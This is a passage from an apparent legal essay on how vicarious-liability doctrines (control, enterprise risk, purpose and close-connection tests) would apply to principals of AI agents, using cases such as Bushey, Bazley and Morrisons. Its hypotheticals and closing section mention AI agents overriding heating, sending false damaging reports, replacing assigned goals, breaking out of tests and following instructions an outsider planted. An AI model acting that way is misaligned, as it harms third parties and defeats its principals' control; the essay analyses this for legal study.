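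Yao explains that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. But the law gives no rule for dividing responsibility between users and developers. Carl could still argue that he was more like a contractor's client than an employer.

The better reply to Carl is that liability depends on the right to control. He had the same powers as Alice and chose not to use them. He could have set a minimum temperature or asked for a warning before the agent turned anything off. An employer can't avoid liability by staying at home, and the caretakers' case shows that leaving workers alone does not give up the right to direct them. This reply also suits the purpose of the control theory, because liability can do most to prevent harm when it falls on someone who has the power to prevent it and is not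 using it.

### An agent without an override

This reply is weaker if the principal has no power to exercise. Suppose the developer sells the heating agent with no means of pausing it, overruling it or narrowing its permissions. A human employee has agreed to follow instructions, so her employer has authority over her even when nobody is giving any. No such agreement binds software, so a landlord can exercise a right to direct it only through the functions the developer has built in.

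Most landlords could still turn the agent off, at least by cutting the power or cancelling the subscription. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, calls algorithms "trainable artifacts with 'off' switches". Shutdown is one of Diamantis's four powers, but it is blunt and does not help a landlord who is asleep when the frost arrives. The developer holds the powers to design and modify the agent, so the control theory points mainly to the developer.

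That result makes sense if the aim is prevention, since the developer could have included an override and the landlord could not. But whether the customer counts as being in control would then depend on the developer's design, and some customers might prefer an agent they cannot override if it reduced their liability. A court could respond that buying such an agent was careless, but that would be direct liability again, and the shopkeeper would have to prove everything it requires.

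Legislation could prevent the situation. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the AI AGENT Act, a bill by the US senator Mark Warner that would require consumer agents to operate under authorisation that is limited in scope and that the user can revoke. If Congress passed it, users would always keep some right to control those agents.

### An agent too fast to supervise

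Speed is a different problem. An agent that sends thousands of emails a minute may do all its damage before its user has read the first one, so the user has no realistic chance to press the stop button in time.

An agent that acts too fast for its user to intervene is less of a problem for the control theory than it seems, because the user can exercise control in advance. Employers have always exercised much of their control this way, through training, rules and the threat of dismissal. A bakery can't grab the wheel when its driver looks at her phone. The user of a fast agent can cap the number of messages, restrict who receives them, require approval for certain kinds or make the agent run more slowly. Any of these limits may make the agent less useful, but the user still has control. This changes only if the product offers no such settings, which makes it similar to an agent without an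 override.

### When control was not enough

The careful landlord is still the hardest case for the control theory. He had the right to control the heating agent and exercised that right sensibly, and the pipes burst anyway. A court could hold him liable because he had the right. It is harder to justify liability on the ground that he could have prevented the damage, since no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. Liability might encourage him to switch to a better agent or to look for a precaution that nobody has thought of, but the developer is probably in a better position to find one.

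Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), accepts the standard definition, under which an agent acts subject to the principal's control. But she bases responsibility on the principal's voluntary decision to use an agent, not on what the principal could have done at the time. She compares agency to a technology because it lets people do more than they could alone. A principal who chooses to use it should bear the foreseeable consequences, including some that result from unauthorised acts, and is entitled to the benefits in return.

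Dalley was writing about human agents, but her argument also covers the careful landlord, and even a landlord whose agent has no override. Each chose to have an agent run the heating, keeps whatever it saves on fuel, and can foresee that it will sometimes make mistakes. The argument rests on choice and benefit and has little to do with control. Holt had already relied on benefit when he held that a master could be liable for a stubble fire the master never ordered.

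## What does the enterprise-risk theory say, and where does it stop?

Holt and Dalley both pointed to the benefit a principal gets from having someone else do the work. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a federal appeals court in New York went further and held an employer liable for an act that did not benefit the employer. The case is now a standard illustration of the enterprise-risk theory.

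### A drunken sailor and a drydock

In March 1963 the Tamaroa, a US Coast Guard ship, was under repair in Brooklyn, resting on blocks in a floating drydock owned by a company called Bushey. Workers had raised the dock by pumping water out of its tanks, and opening the valves would let the water back in. The crew still lived aboard at the government's request, so sailors returning from leave had to climb a ladder and walk along the top of a dock wall to reach the ship.

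Shortly after midnight on 14 March, a seaman named Lane came back drunk. On his way along the wall he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, which opened the valves on one side of the dock. According to the trial judge, Weinstein (1967), in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, Lane told a crewmate that he had "turned some valves", but the man thought he was joking, and another walked away because Lane was drunk. By 12.50 the dock had tilted so far that the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. Nobody was hurt, but Bushey claimed $750,000 from the government for the damage to its dock.

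Lane had an unblemished record, and Weinstein thought reasonable precautions by his officers would probably not have stopped him. Bushey therefore could not win by blaming the officers and had to show that Lane was within the scope of his employment when he turned the wheels.

The government relied on the American Law Institute's 1958 Restatement, under which an employee acts within the scope of his employment only if he acts at least partly to serve his employer. Judge Henry Friendly wrote the appeal judgment, which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints. He agreed that Lane could not have thought he was serving the Coast Guard, but considered the motive test artificial. In a 1936 case, a drunken boatswain had knocked a sailor out of his bunk, told him to get to work and kept fighting him. The court decided the boatswain might have believed he was acting in the ship's interest.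 Friendly thought it unrealistic to hold an employer liable for the boatswain but not for Lane, since both were the kind of trouble that comes with running a ship.

Friendly thought it would be unjust for a business to avoid paying for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". Sailors were known to drink ashore, and the Tamaroa's crew had to cross the dock to get to their beds. It was foreseeable that one of them might damage something there, carelessly or on purpose. Friendly did not think it mattered that nobody could have foreseen Lane turning those particular wheels.

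Friendly also explained where liability would stop. The government would not have had to pay if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, or caused a street accident on his way back. Any drunk might do those things, so the Coast Guard's activities added nothing to the risks that people in Brooklyn already faced. In another example, which Friendly took from Weinstein, Lane recognises the dock's security guard as his wife's lover and shoots him. The cause would then have been Lane's marriage and not his work, even though the shooting happened on the dock.

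The two judges agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Weinstein had argued that an employer chooses, trains and supervises its workers and can usually insure more cheaply than the people they injure. A dock owner who tried to vet other people's sailors would offend customers and unions. Friendly doubted that making the Coast Guard pay would prevent accidents. The obvious precaution was a lock on the valves, which most modern drydocks already had. If Bushey had been left with the loss, its insurer might have pressed it to fit one. Shipowners could insist on locks before bringing their ships in, but he thought this unlikely in practice. He therefore based his decision on fairness, even though liability may have fallen on the party less able to prevent another accident.

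### Abuse in a children's home

In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada applied similar reasoning to a much more serious wrong. The Children's Foundation, a non-profit, ran two homes for emotionally troubled children aged six to twelve. Its staff acted as parents, which included bathing the children and putting them to bed. The Foundation made checks on Curry and was told he was suitable before it hired him, but he was a paedophile and sexually abused a boy in his care, Patrick Bazley. The Foundation dismissed Curry as soon as it confirmed that he had abused a child. In 1992, a court convicted him on 19 counts of sexual abuse, two of them concerning Bazley.

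The Canadian judges assumed that the Foundation had not been negligent and considered only whether it was vicariously liable. Under the usual test, which came from an English textbook, an employer was liable for an unauthorised act if it was an improper way of doing authorised work. The trial judge held that the abuse met this test because Curry committed it while putting the boy to bed, which was one of his duties. Justice McLachlin, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but found the test unhelpful because a judge could just as easily describe the abuse as a separate act, unrelated to putting children to bed. The test gave no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

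McLachlin examined the cases where courts had already held employers liable for unauthorised wrongs. Some of the employees had been trying to further the employer's aims. Others, such as nightclub bouncers, had lost their tempers in jobs that involved confrontation. Courts had also made employers pay when dishonest staff stole from customers, although a bank clerk who steals is not furthering the bank's aims. She concluded that in all these cases the employer's enterprise had created the risk that led to the wrong.

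For sexual abuse, she held that a court should consider whether the enterprise, and the power it gave the employee, "materially increased" the risk. It is not enough that the wrong happened at work and during working hours. Her judgment lists five factors for intentional wrongs:

- the opportunity the job gave the employee to abuse his power
- how far the wrong may have furthered the employer's aims
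- how far it arose from friction, confrontation or intimacy that was inherent in the work
- how much power the employee had over the victim
- how vulnerable potential victims were to misuse of that power

The Court held the Foundation liable because Curry's job gave him a parent's authority over vulnerable children and regular time alone with them, even though the abuse did not further the Foundation's aims. It refused to exempt non-profit organisations. McLachlin was more hopeful than Friendly that liability would prevent harm. She thought it might lead charities to take every possible precaution, including some that negligence law does not require. English judges later moved in the same direction but have since retreated.

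### Why should the enterprise pay?

*The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (Keating, 2001) traces the theory to the workers' compensation laws passed in England and the United States around 1900. These laws made employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault. In 1923 the legal scholar Young B. Smith argued that the same reasoning justified vicarious liability. He argued that if some injuries are an inevitable result of running an industry, the industry should bear their cost, whether the injured are workers or passers-by. An employer can insure against the cost and recover the premium through slightly higher prices, whereas an injured person may have to bear the whole loss.

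The legal scholar Guido Calabresi turned this into a general economic argument in 1961. Suppose the bakery delivers a million loaves a year and its drivers' mistakes cost other people £20,000 in an average year, or 2 pence a loaf. If the victims bear that cost, bread sells for 2 pence less than it costs to supply, and people buy more of it than they would at the full price. Charging the bakery corrects the price. Charging it for accidents unrelated to delivering bread would be equally wrong, because bread would then be too expensive and people would buy too little. The argument therefore supports both holding the bakery liable and limiting its liability.

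The enterprise-risk theory does not fully explain the existing rule of vicarious liability. A bakery's driver may injure pedestrians without doing anything wrong, and those injuries are also a cost of delivering bread. On Calabresi's reasoning the bakery should pay for them, but vicarious liability does not cover them. Keating treats this as a sign that the enterprise principle has to compete with the older principle of fault. Friendly raised a different difficulty. Citing Calabresi himself, he argued that charging an enterprise improves the use of resources only if the enterprise is likely to respond by thinking about prevention.

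Another argument, which does not depend on preventing harm, is that fairness requires people who gain from an activity to bear the losses it inflicts on others. Keating illustrates this with *Lubin v. Iowa City*, a 1964 case in which a city waterworks left its pipes in the ground until they burst. Digging them up for inspection would have cost more than it was worth, so the city was not negligent. The court still made it pay the owner of property damaged by a burst pipe. Forgoing inspections saved money for customers as a whole, and the court thought it unjust for the few people whose property flooded to pay for that saving.

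The landlord similarly saves wages and fuel by letting an agent run the heating without someone approving every change. That may be sensible, but the shopkeeper whose stock was ruined gets none of the savings. Diamantis's requirement that a company claim substantial benefits from an algorithm rests on the same idea. The benefit must come from the activity, but it need not come from the harmful act. The Coast Guard gained nothing when Lane turned the wheels, but it benefited from having its crew live aboard during repairs.

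The Children's Foundation is harder to fit into this account, because it made no profit and served the children themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that such organisations do needed work for the whole community. The Court held the Foundation liable anyway because, as between the Foundation and an innocent child, the Foundation had created and managed the risk. This is still an argument about fairness, but it depends more on who created the risk than on who gained from it.

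Huberman reads enterprise liability in a third way, as joint responsibility for what the enterprise does. The bakery and its driver deliver bread together. The bakery treats the deliveries as its own when it bills the shops, so it cannot treat a collision on the same round as the driver's alone. This explains why a business that loses money is as liable as one that makes a profit. It is less clear how well it explains *Bushey*, because flooding the dock was not part of what the Coast Guard and its sailors were doing together. Software also cannot bear responsibility, so with an AI agent, either the principal bears all of it or joint responsibility does not apply.

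### Would the harm have happened without the enterprise?

In *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* (1988), an article that the Supreme Court of Canada cited, the legal scholar Alan Sykes offered a more exact way to connect a harm to a business. He called it enterprise causation. A court asks how far the probability of the harm would fall if the enterprise did not exist. If the probability would fall to zero, the enterprise fully caused the harm. If it would stay the same, the enterprise did not cause it at all, and many cases lie in between. As a fraction:

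enterprise causation = (probability with the enterprise − probability without it) ÷ probability with the enterprise

This explains Friendly's examples. Without his Coast Guard job, Lane would almost certainly not have been on that dock wall, so the fraction for the flooding is close to 1. He could have got drunk and burned down a bar while working for anyone, so the fraction for the fire is close to 0.

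Suppose a large letting agency uses an AI agent to chase late rent from 50,000 tenants. While looking up a tenant, the agent confuses her with someone of the same name and tells the relative who guarantees her rent that she has a conviction for fraud. Using invented figures, assume that the chance of a guarantor receiving such a false report about any one tenant is 1 in 10,000 a year with the agency in business, and 1 in 1,000,000 without it. Enterprise causation is then 0.99, because 99 per cent of the risk would disappear without the agency.

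Sykes's question is how much of the risk would disappear without the enterprise, which here is the business of collecting rent. The agency might object that without the AI agent it would hire clerks, who would make the same mistake about half as often. Replacing the agent with clerks would then remove only half the risk, or none of it if the agent were more reliable than clerks. But the comparison is with not collecting rent at all. Similarly, the carelessness of the bakery's driver is still a risk of delivering bread, even if another bakery's driver would have been just as careless.

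Sykes's test excludes fewer harms when the worker is software. If the Coast Guard had never employed Lane, he would still have been married and might still have shot his wife's lover. The letting agency's AI agent has no life outside the business, so almost none of the harm it does on its own initiative would happen without the agency. The test can still exclude harm caused by outsiders. If a fraudster took over the agent to send scam messages that he could equally well have sent through someone else's system, the recipients would have been in nearly as much danger without the agency, so enterprise causation would be low.

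### Predictable risks and unpredictable accidents

Friendly distinguished two kinds of foresight. In negligence, a court considers whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a danger and taken a precaution against it. In vicarious liability, he thought, the employer should expect the harm that its activity will probably cause over the long run "in spite of all reasonable precautions". An employer can expect such harm without predicting any single accident, much as a motor insurer can set a premium without knowing which customers will crash.

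The letting agency can do the same. If each of its 50,000 tenants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely reported for fraud in a given year, it should expect about five false reports a year. It can't know which tenants will be affected, what will confuse the agent or exactly what the agent will write. Any one report may surprise everyone involved, including the developer, even though they should all expect some false reports.

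This matters because AI agents choose their own steps, so the people behind them can nearly always say truthfully that they did not foresee a particular step. That may be a good defence to a negligence claim, at least if they took reasonable care. Under the enterprise-risk theory it is a weak defence as long as the harm is of a kind that comes with the activity. The landlord can be liable even without foreseeing that the agent would turn off the heating on the coldest night of the year, because an agent that controls a building's heating will sometimes set it badly and damage property.

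Insurers have long records of van accidents, and there were many earlier cases about drunken sailors. With a new kind of AI agent, perhaps nobody yet knows which harms are typical. A court might have to rely on tests, reported incidents and the agent's permissions. The first victims of a new kind of failure will therefore find it harder than later victims to show that the failure is characteristic.

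### Is "characteristic" too elastic?

Courts have reached different results on fairly similar facts. Keating compares two California Supreme Court decisions. In 1991 the court held that a city could be vicariously liable for a police officer who stopped a woman for erratic driving, took her home and raped her. In 1995 it held that a hospital was not liable for a technician who molested a pregnant patient while pretending to continue an ultrasound examination. The court distinguished the cases on the ground that the officer had legal power over his victim, whereas the technician had only abused the patient's trust. Justice Kennard, who wrote the 1991 judgment, dissented in 1995 because she thought a jury could find that the intimacy of the examination had contributed to the assault.

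The Supreme Court of Canada had the same trouble the day it decided *Bazley*. In *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, a youth club's programme director had sexually assaulted children who belonged to the club. According to ehlaw.ca, the court rejected liability by four to three because the majority thought the link between the club's activities and the abuse was too weak. The club offered group recreation, while the Foundation's staff in *Bazley* had acted as parents.

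Weinstein preferred a risk test to a motive test, but he also wrote that it was "not particularly helpful" to ask whether misconduct was a risk of the business, since the answer depended on policy. Friendly conceded that his rule lacked sharp contours but did not consider this a fatal objection.

Keating replies that judges disagree about the boundary because they disagree about the reason for liability, and that those who secretly prefer fault interpret an employee's job narrowly. *Jacobi* offers some support for this. A York University text, *Vicarious Liability: The Two Approaches*, describes Justice Binnie's majority judgment as an attempt to update an older approach, in which an employer was not liable if the employee "went rogue" for personal benefit. The older tests were not precise either, as the case of the drunken boatswain shows. But even judges who accept the enterprise-risk theory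 have to decide how to describe the enterprise before a comparison with ordinary life can help them. A defamatory email from a landlord's agent looks bizarre if the landlord's activity is heating a building, but much less surprising if it is running an AI agent with access to his email.

### Does the theory just pick the deeper pocket?

Employers usually have more money than employees, and often more than victims. Weinstein openly counted this in favour of liability. Bushey was a company with substantial resources, but Weinstein thought a general rule should reflect the typical victim, an individual of modest means.

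Judge Richard Posner dismissed such arguments in a 1990 case about a chemical spill, which Open Casebook also reprints. A lawyer pointed out that the chemical manufacturer was huge and that his own client, a small railway company, had almost gone broke. "Well, so what?" Posner wrote. He explained that a corporation is a set of contracts, that its customers, workers or investors may end up bearing the cost, and that it is difficult to work out which of them does.

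The limits Friendly set on the theory answer much of this objection. The United States government can afford to pay more than almost any other defendant, but he would not have made it pay for the burned bar. McLachlin similarly warned that charging employers for costs unrelated to their risks would turn them into involuntary insurers. The theory can also favour the richer party. If the landlord is a pensioner with one building and the ruined stock belongs to a national chain of shops, the pensioner still has to pay. Spreading losses is a welcome effect of liability in many cases, but it can't be the main reason for holding the pensioner liable.

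### Does it prove too much?

Accidents usually result from more than one activity. Drunken sailors are a characteristic risk both of running ships and of running a drydock like Bushey's, where crews sleep aboard ships under repair. The principle that an enterprise must bear the harms typical of its activity therefore seems to support leaving the loss with Bushey as much as moving it to the Coast Guard.

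Keating accepts that the theory needs a way to assign harms to one activity or the other, and he finds a partial answer in American law on blasting. Someone who uses explosives is normally strictly liable for the damage. But if the noise frightens mink on a nearby farm into killing their young, the farmer generally can't recover, because the loss comes from the unusual sensitivity of mink. A dock owner's unlocked valves are arguably closer to the mink than Friendly allowed. The shopkeeper next to the landlord's building has a better case than Bushey, because keeping stock in a shop is ordinary and she had no dealings with the agent that burst the pipes.

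Independent contractors pose a different problem for the theory. If the bakery stops employing drivers and hires a courier firm, collisions are as much a part of delivering bread as before, yet the bakery is generally no longer liable for them. A defender of the theory can reply that the courier firm is also an enterprise, which pays for its own accidents and includes the cost in its charges, so the bakery still pays indirectly. That is true only if the contractor can pay. An AI agent cannot, so the cost of its mistakes will reach the landlord only if the law makes him liable, or makes the developer liable and the developer raises its price.

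## When does an employee's deviation release the employer?

An employer is not liable for everything an employee does during the working day. Lawyers still describe the limit in the words of an English judge, Baron Parke, in *Joel v Morison* (1834). Parke said that a master is liable if his driver goes out of his way while on the master's business, even against implied orders, but not if the driver is "going on a frolic of his own". Morison's horse and cart had knocked Joel down as he crossed Bishopsgate, a street in the City of London. The driver's work did not take him through the City, but he had gone out of his way to visit a friend. Morison argued that he was therefore not liable, but he had to pay.

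Lawyers call a minor deviation a detour and a major one a frolic, but the labels do not help much in deciding a case. Visiting a friend was no part of Morison's business, so a judge could easily have called the trip a frolic. Courts have since looked for a better test. Some ask whether the employee meant to serve the employer, and others ask how closely the wrong was connected with the job. A few follow *Bushey* and *Bazley* and ask whether the wrong was a characteristic risk of the business.

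### Was the employee trying to serve the employer?

According to Geistfeld's *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine* (2024), most American courts use the purpose test, also called the motive test. Under the American Law Institute's 1958 Restatement, conduct was within the scope of employment only if it was of the kind the employee was hired for, happened roughly within the authorised time and place, and was meant at least partly to serve the employer. If the employee used force on purpose, it also had to be force the employer could expect. The Institute dropped the time and place condition in 2006 because many people no longer work fixed hours on their employer's premises. That leaves purpose as the test, so an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all is outside the scope of employment.

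The Institute illustrates this with a junior manager who handles complaints at a fast-food restaurant. A customer swears at him, and he slams his fist into a stack of trays, one of which injures the customer. The restaurant is liable, because he was dealing with a complaint, however badly. Suppose instead that the customer accuses him of misbehaviour outside work, and he follows the customer into the car park and assaults him. The restaurant is not liable, because the manager has left his work to pursue a personal quarrel.

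*Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024), decided by the Maine Supreme Judicial Court, had similar facts. In August 2020 two women bought iced coffee at a McDonald's drive-through and asked for a cup of ice. An employee told them to go round again, but a colleague gave them the ice. Shortly afterwards they saw the first employee in the car park, where he had been taking food to another car. One of them wished him a good day by name, and he swore at them and called them a racial slur. The women sued the company that ran the restaurant under Maine's anti-discrimination law and lost.

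The judges accepted that the man was at work and under his employer's control. But they thought the slur was so extreme, and so remote from the company's interests, that he could not have meant it to serve the company. They relied partly on the company's zero-tolerance policy, its staff training, the absence of earlier complaints and its decision to dismiss him within a week. A company that tolerated discrimination would have been more likely to lose.

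This is reasonable evidence of what an employee might think his employer wants. But it also makes the employer's conduct relevant to a kind of liability that is not supposed to depend on fault. Riverbend's ban on discrimination helped it escape liability, although the bakery's ban on phones does not protect it when its driver ignores the ban.

The American Law Institute defends the purpose test partly on the ground that it would be unfair and unrealistic to treat someone pursuing only his own ends as his employer's representative. Sharkey explains in *Institutional Liability for Employees’ Intentional Torts* that the Institute also argues that making employers pay for conduct they cannot control gives them no reason to take precautions. It also thinks employers cannot reasonably insure against risks they cannot identify or measure. These arguments may hold for many private quarrels, but an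 employee's purpose is a poor guide to what his employer can control. Training in how to deal with rude customers, for example, might prevent an assault in the car park as well as an outburst at the counter.

### How closely was the wrong connected with the job?

English courts take a different approach, which comes from *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001). The warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys there. He was plainly not trying to serve the school, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held his employer liable. Drawing on *Bazley*, the judges asked whether the abuse was so closely connected with the warden's job that it would be fair and just to hold the employer liable. The school had trusted him to look after the boys, and he abused them while he was supposed to be caring for them.

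The test is flexible, and by 2016 it seemed to cover a wide range of conduct. In *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets*, the UK Supreme Court held a supermarket chain liable for a petrol station attendant who had followed a customer to his car and attacked him. One judge wrote that the attendant's motive was irrelevant.

The same company returned to court four years later in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, a member of Morrisons' internal audit team, received a verbal warning for minor misconduct in July 2013 and resented it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another skirmish on the boundaries of vicarious liability* (2020). That November the company gave him payroll data for its whole workforce to send to its auditors. He also copied the data onto a USB stick and took it home. In January 2014 he put it on a file-sharing website, and he later sent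 it to newspapers. He went to prison for eight years. More than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons, and the trial judge and the Court of Appeal both held it vicariously liable.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), it found that publishing the data was not part of Skelton's "field of activities", because nobody had authorised him to do it. The opportunity his job gave him to leak the data was not enough to make Morrisons liable. The Court also explained that the remark about motive in *Mohamud* was misleading out of context. The petrol station attendant had at least purported to act for his employer when he ordered the customer to stay away, whereas Skelton was trying to harm Morrisons, and making it pay would have helped him.

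7BR's *Misunderstandings about Vicarious Liability* (2020) described the decision as potentially narrowing the law and, at first glance, hard to reconcile with *Mohamud*. The decision brought English law closer to the American purpose test. It made claims harder to win against the employer of someone acting out of personal spite, although *Lister* shows that an employee's purpose is not decisive in England.

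### A rape by a friend who was also an elder

The Supreme Court applied the test to a rape in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). Mrs B and her husband were close friends of Mark Sewell, an elder of their congregation, and his wife. In late 1989 Sewell began to drink heavily, seemed depressed and flirted with Mrs B. She raised her concerns with his father, also an elder, who told her Sewell needed love and support. On 30 April 1990, after evangelising door to door, the two couples went back to the Sewells' house. Sewell's wife asked Mrs B to talk to him. Mrs B went to a back room to persuade him to seek help from the elders, and he raped her. In 2014 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for this and other offences.

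Mrs B won £62,000 at trial and won again in the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It accepted that being an elder was sufficiently like being an employee, but held that the rape was not closely enough connected to that role. Sewell was not carrying out any of an elder's duties at the time, and he was mainly abusing his position as a close friend. The Court thought it unrealistic to suggest that an elder was always on duty when he was with members of the congregation. It also distinguished the rape, "a shocking one-off attack", from a gradual abuse of authority.

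Both sides had accepted at trial that, without Sewell's status as an elder and his father's instruction, Mrs B would have ended the friendship. This was the hardest fact for the Court's view, because it made Sewell's role one of the reasons she was in the house. The judges replied that such a cause does not by itself create a close connection. As a final check they considered enterprise risk, and found no convincing reason for the organisation to bear the cost. That conclusion is open to argument, because a court following *Bazley* would have considered whether the elders' religious authority had materially increased the risk to Mrs B, and the father's instruction suggests that it might have.

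A claimant can still win under the narrower test if the employee was using the powers of the job. 12KBW's *BXB applied by Privy Council* (2026) reports a case from the Bahamas in which a senior immigration officer raped a woman whom he had ostensibly detained on official business. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, upheld the state's liability. The officer's only relationship with the woman came from the detention.

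### Would the employee have done it anyway?

 

In *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, Sykes (1988) also applies his idea of enterprise causation to employees who deviate from their work. If employees could pay for all the harm they caused and bargain freely with their employers about who bears the risk, it would make little difference which of them the law held liable, because wages would adjust. In practice, many employees cannot pay. Holding the employer liable can then keep the business from growing too large, for the reason Calabresi gave, and encourage it to prevent harm. Sykes argues that liability for a deviation makes sense only if it still brings enough of these benefits.

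In one of his examples, a man has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10,000 of harm if he is unemployed, and a 20 per cent chance if a shop employs him. Hiring him raises the expected harm from $1,000 to $2,000, so the shop should ideally bear the extra $1,000. The shop will employ too few people if it has to pay for all the harm he does, which averages $2,000, and too many if it pays nothing. Courts normally make an employer pay for all of a loss or none of it, so one of these errors is unavoidable. The larger the share of the risk that comes from the job, the stronger the case for making the employer pay.

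Whether the employer should be liable also depends on whether it can prevent the harm. If the job does not add to the risk and the employer cannot reduce it, liability only raises the employer's costs. If the job does not add to the risk but the employer could cheaply prevent the harm, Sykes prefers to hold the employer liable only when it carelessly fails to do so. Employer liability can also make employees less careful. An employer that cannot watch a short-term worker may have no threat except to sue him for reimbursement, which employers rarely do. The worker may then have less to fear than if the victim could sue only him.

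Now suppose the bakery's driver stops at a pharmacy one mile off her route and hits a cyclist on the way there. Otherwise, she would have driven there from home that evening, an eight-mile round trip. The job has not made this errand more dangerous. If the bakery had to pay, it might ban personal errands, and she would drive eight extra miles instead of two. Sykes would therefore release the bakery, even though the accident happened during working hours in its van.

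He would hold the employer liable if the employee probably would not have run that sort of errand without the job, such as sightseeing on a business trip. He would also hold the employer liable if the job substantially increased the risk for some other reason, for example by sending the employee to drive in an unfamiliar city. On this approach, Morison would probably still be liable. His driver might have visited the friend even without the job, but perhaps on foot, in which case he could not have run Joel over.

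Sykes thinks courts often focus on the wrong facts. Many consider the length of the detour, and in 1921 a New York court held an oil company liable for an accident after a detour of only four blocks. But length doesn't show whether the job made the detour possible. An employee may have run a short errand anyway, and may have been able to make a long detour only because of the job. Other courts ask whether the employer could have foreseen the detour. Sykes replies that, for prevention, it matters whether the employer could foresee an accident, not where it would happen, and accidents are a foreseeable result of sending people out to drive.

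Sykes's rule would be harder to apply than the ones he criticises. A court can measure four blocks on a map, but it may have only the driver's word for whether she would have gone to the pharmacy that evening. The rule also leaves the cyclist with nothing if the driver is uninsured and cannot pay. Sykes suggests that a public compensation fund for road accidents would deal with that problem better than charging employers for errands unrelated to their business.

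Sykes would hold an employer liable for an employee's deliberate wrong, even one with an entirely personal motive, if the job was a large part of the cause and employer liability would not excessively weaken the employee's own incentive to behave. He discusses a case in which a deliveryman raped a customer after his job got him into her home. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find the trucking company liable. Sykes considers that result efficient if the man's job greatly increased the probability of the rape.

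### Geistfeld's case against the purpose test

Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that the purpose test leaves out facts that should matter. His main example is *Burton v. Chen*, a 2023 Utah Supreme Court decision. A patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication unless she performed sexual acts. Although his job gave him power over medication she needed, the court held that his employer was not vicariously liable, because the alleged conduct was not of the general kind he was employed to perform.

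The purpose test is also vague in borderline cases. In another Utah case, a security guard at a steel plant caused a crash while fetching lunch from a nearby café. The court thought a jury might find that she was serving her employer, partly because employers benefit when staff have eaten. Geistfeld cites research suggesting that happier workers are more productive. If that benefit is enough, almost anything an employee enjoys could serve the employer. In 2022 the Texas Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in the case of an oilfield worker who crashed after collecting food and water for a shift.

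Geistfeld's deeper objection is to the reason for the test. Agency law treats an agent as an extension of the principal. This explains why an employer is liable for a tort it ordered, but less clearly why it should be liable for one it forbade. Laski found the same difficulty in the idea of an implied command. An employee who carelessly injures someone while trying to do her job may mean well, but that does not mean her employer authorised the carelessness. Geistfeld thinks the better explanation for the employer's liability is that employers can foresee that some employees will be careless or overzealous.

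Because he bases liability on foreseeability, he would extend it beyond employees who mean well. He would make the employer liable for harm that results from a "tortious risk", a risk of employee wrongdoing that the employment relationship foreseeably created. A court would first consider whether the job raised the risk of that kind of wrong above its ordinary level in the community, and then whether that increased risk led to the injury. An employee's purpose of serving the employer would normally be enough for liability but would not be required.

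The second step excludes coincidences. Geistfeld compares an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding railcar. The car was under the tree at that moment because it was speeding, but its speed did not cause the tree to fall. Similarly, an assault does not become the employer's responsibility merely because the job put two people in the same building. At the pain clinic, the assistant's control over medication and his time alone with patients arguably did increase the danger of assault. This step also helps explain the guard's case. Her employer allowed only short breaks, which gave her a reason to hurry, so the job may have made her drive more dangerously.

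Geistfeld's test is close to the enterprise-risk theory, and he reaches the same result as Friendly in *Bushey* by much the same comparison with ordinary life. His test differs mainly in its legal basis, the idea of a tortious risk, which judges already use in ordinary negligence cases. He hopes they will therefore find it easier to accept than the enterprise-risk theory, which he thinks most American courts have rejected because it has no clear stopping point. Cuts, for example, are characteristic of selling knives, but knife sellers do not pay for all of them. The comparison with ordinary life is still difficult under his test. Sexual assaults happen both at work and elsewhere, and Geistfeld admits that it can be hard to tell whether a particular workplace increased the risk.

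### Four cases compared

The table shows how the purpose, control and enterprise-risk tests would apply to cases described above. Control here means the power to direct what the employee was doing at the time. The entries under the tests are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Purpose | Control | Enterprise risk | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morison's driver visits a friend and hits Joel | Liable, if the visit only interrupted his work | Liable: Morison could direct the route | Probably liable: the job put him in charge of a cart | Liable |
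| Skelton publishes Morrisons' payroll data | Not liable: he meant to harm Morrisons | Doubtful: Morrisons controlled his access, but he published the data privately | Probably liable: the job gave him everyone's data | Not liable |
| A McDonald's worker shouts a racial slur at customers | Not liable: the slur served no purpose of the company | Liable: he was at work and under supervision | Arguable: friction with customers comes with the job | Not liable |
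| Sewell rapes Mrs B at his home | Not liable | Not liable: he was not acting as an elder | Disputed: his status helped to keep the friendship going | Not liable |

Skelton's case shows the difference between control and enterprise risk most clearly. Morrisons could have limited what he copied at work, but it could not direct what he did with a USB stick at home two months later. Yet a company that gives someone its whole workforce's payroll data creates a danger that would hardly exist otherwise. The employees whose details he published had no say in who handled their data.

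The control test can also favour liability where Sykes's version of enterprise risk does not. The bakery could forbid its driver to stop at the pharmacy, so the control test favours making it pay for the cyclist's injuries. On Sykes's version, the bakery should not pay, because the driver would have driven there anyway.

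## Is the principal released when an AI agent departs from its task?

A bakery's delivery driver who abandons her round and heads for the beach may be on a "frolic of her own", and if so, the bakery is not liable for any crash she causes. AI agents also do things that their principals neither asked for nor allowed. "Departure" is a useful word for such acts because it leaves open whether the principal should be liable.

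An agent may pursue its assigned goal by a bad method, replace that goal with another, break out of a test, or follow instructions that an outsider planted. A rule that works well for one of these cases can give odd results for the others.

### A bad method for the assigned goal

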